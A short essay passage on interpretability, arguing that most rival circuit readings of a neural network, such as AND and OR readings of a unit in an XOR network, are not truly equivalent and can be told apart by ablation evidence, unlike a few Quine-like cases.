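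Most rival circuit readings are unlike the equivalent formulations of mechanics. They agree on the inputs and interventions that researchers have tested, but nobody has proved that they agree on the rest. Often there is also no formula for converting one reading into the other, as p = mv converts velocity into momentum. The AND and OR readings of h₁ in the XOR network, for example, have no such formula. Readings that place an algorithm in different layers usually imply different results from ablating those layers. The comparison with mechanics is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for evidence that favors one reading over another.

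Only a small group of cases comes close to Quine's rival translations, and in these a pluralist can safely accept both readings. One example is a pair of logic-gate readings that differ only in swapping true and false throughout. Another is a pair of descriptions of one activation in two different bases, as long as nobody claims that the network's computation depends on one set of axes.
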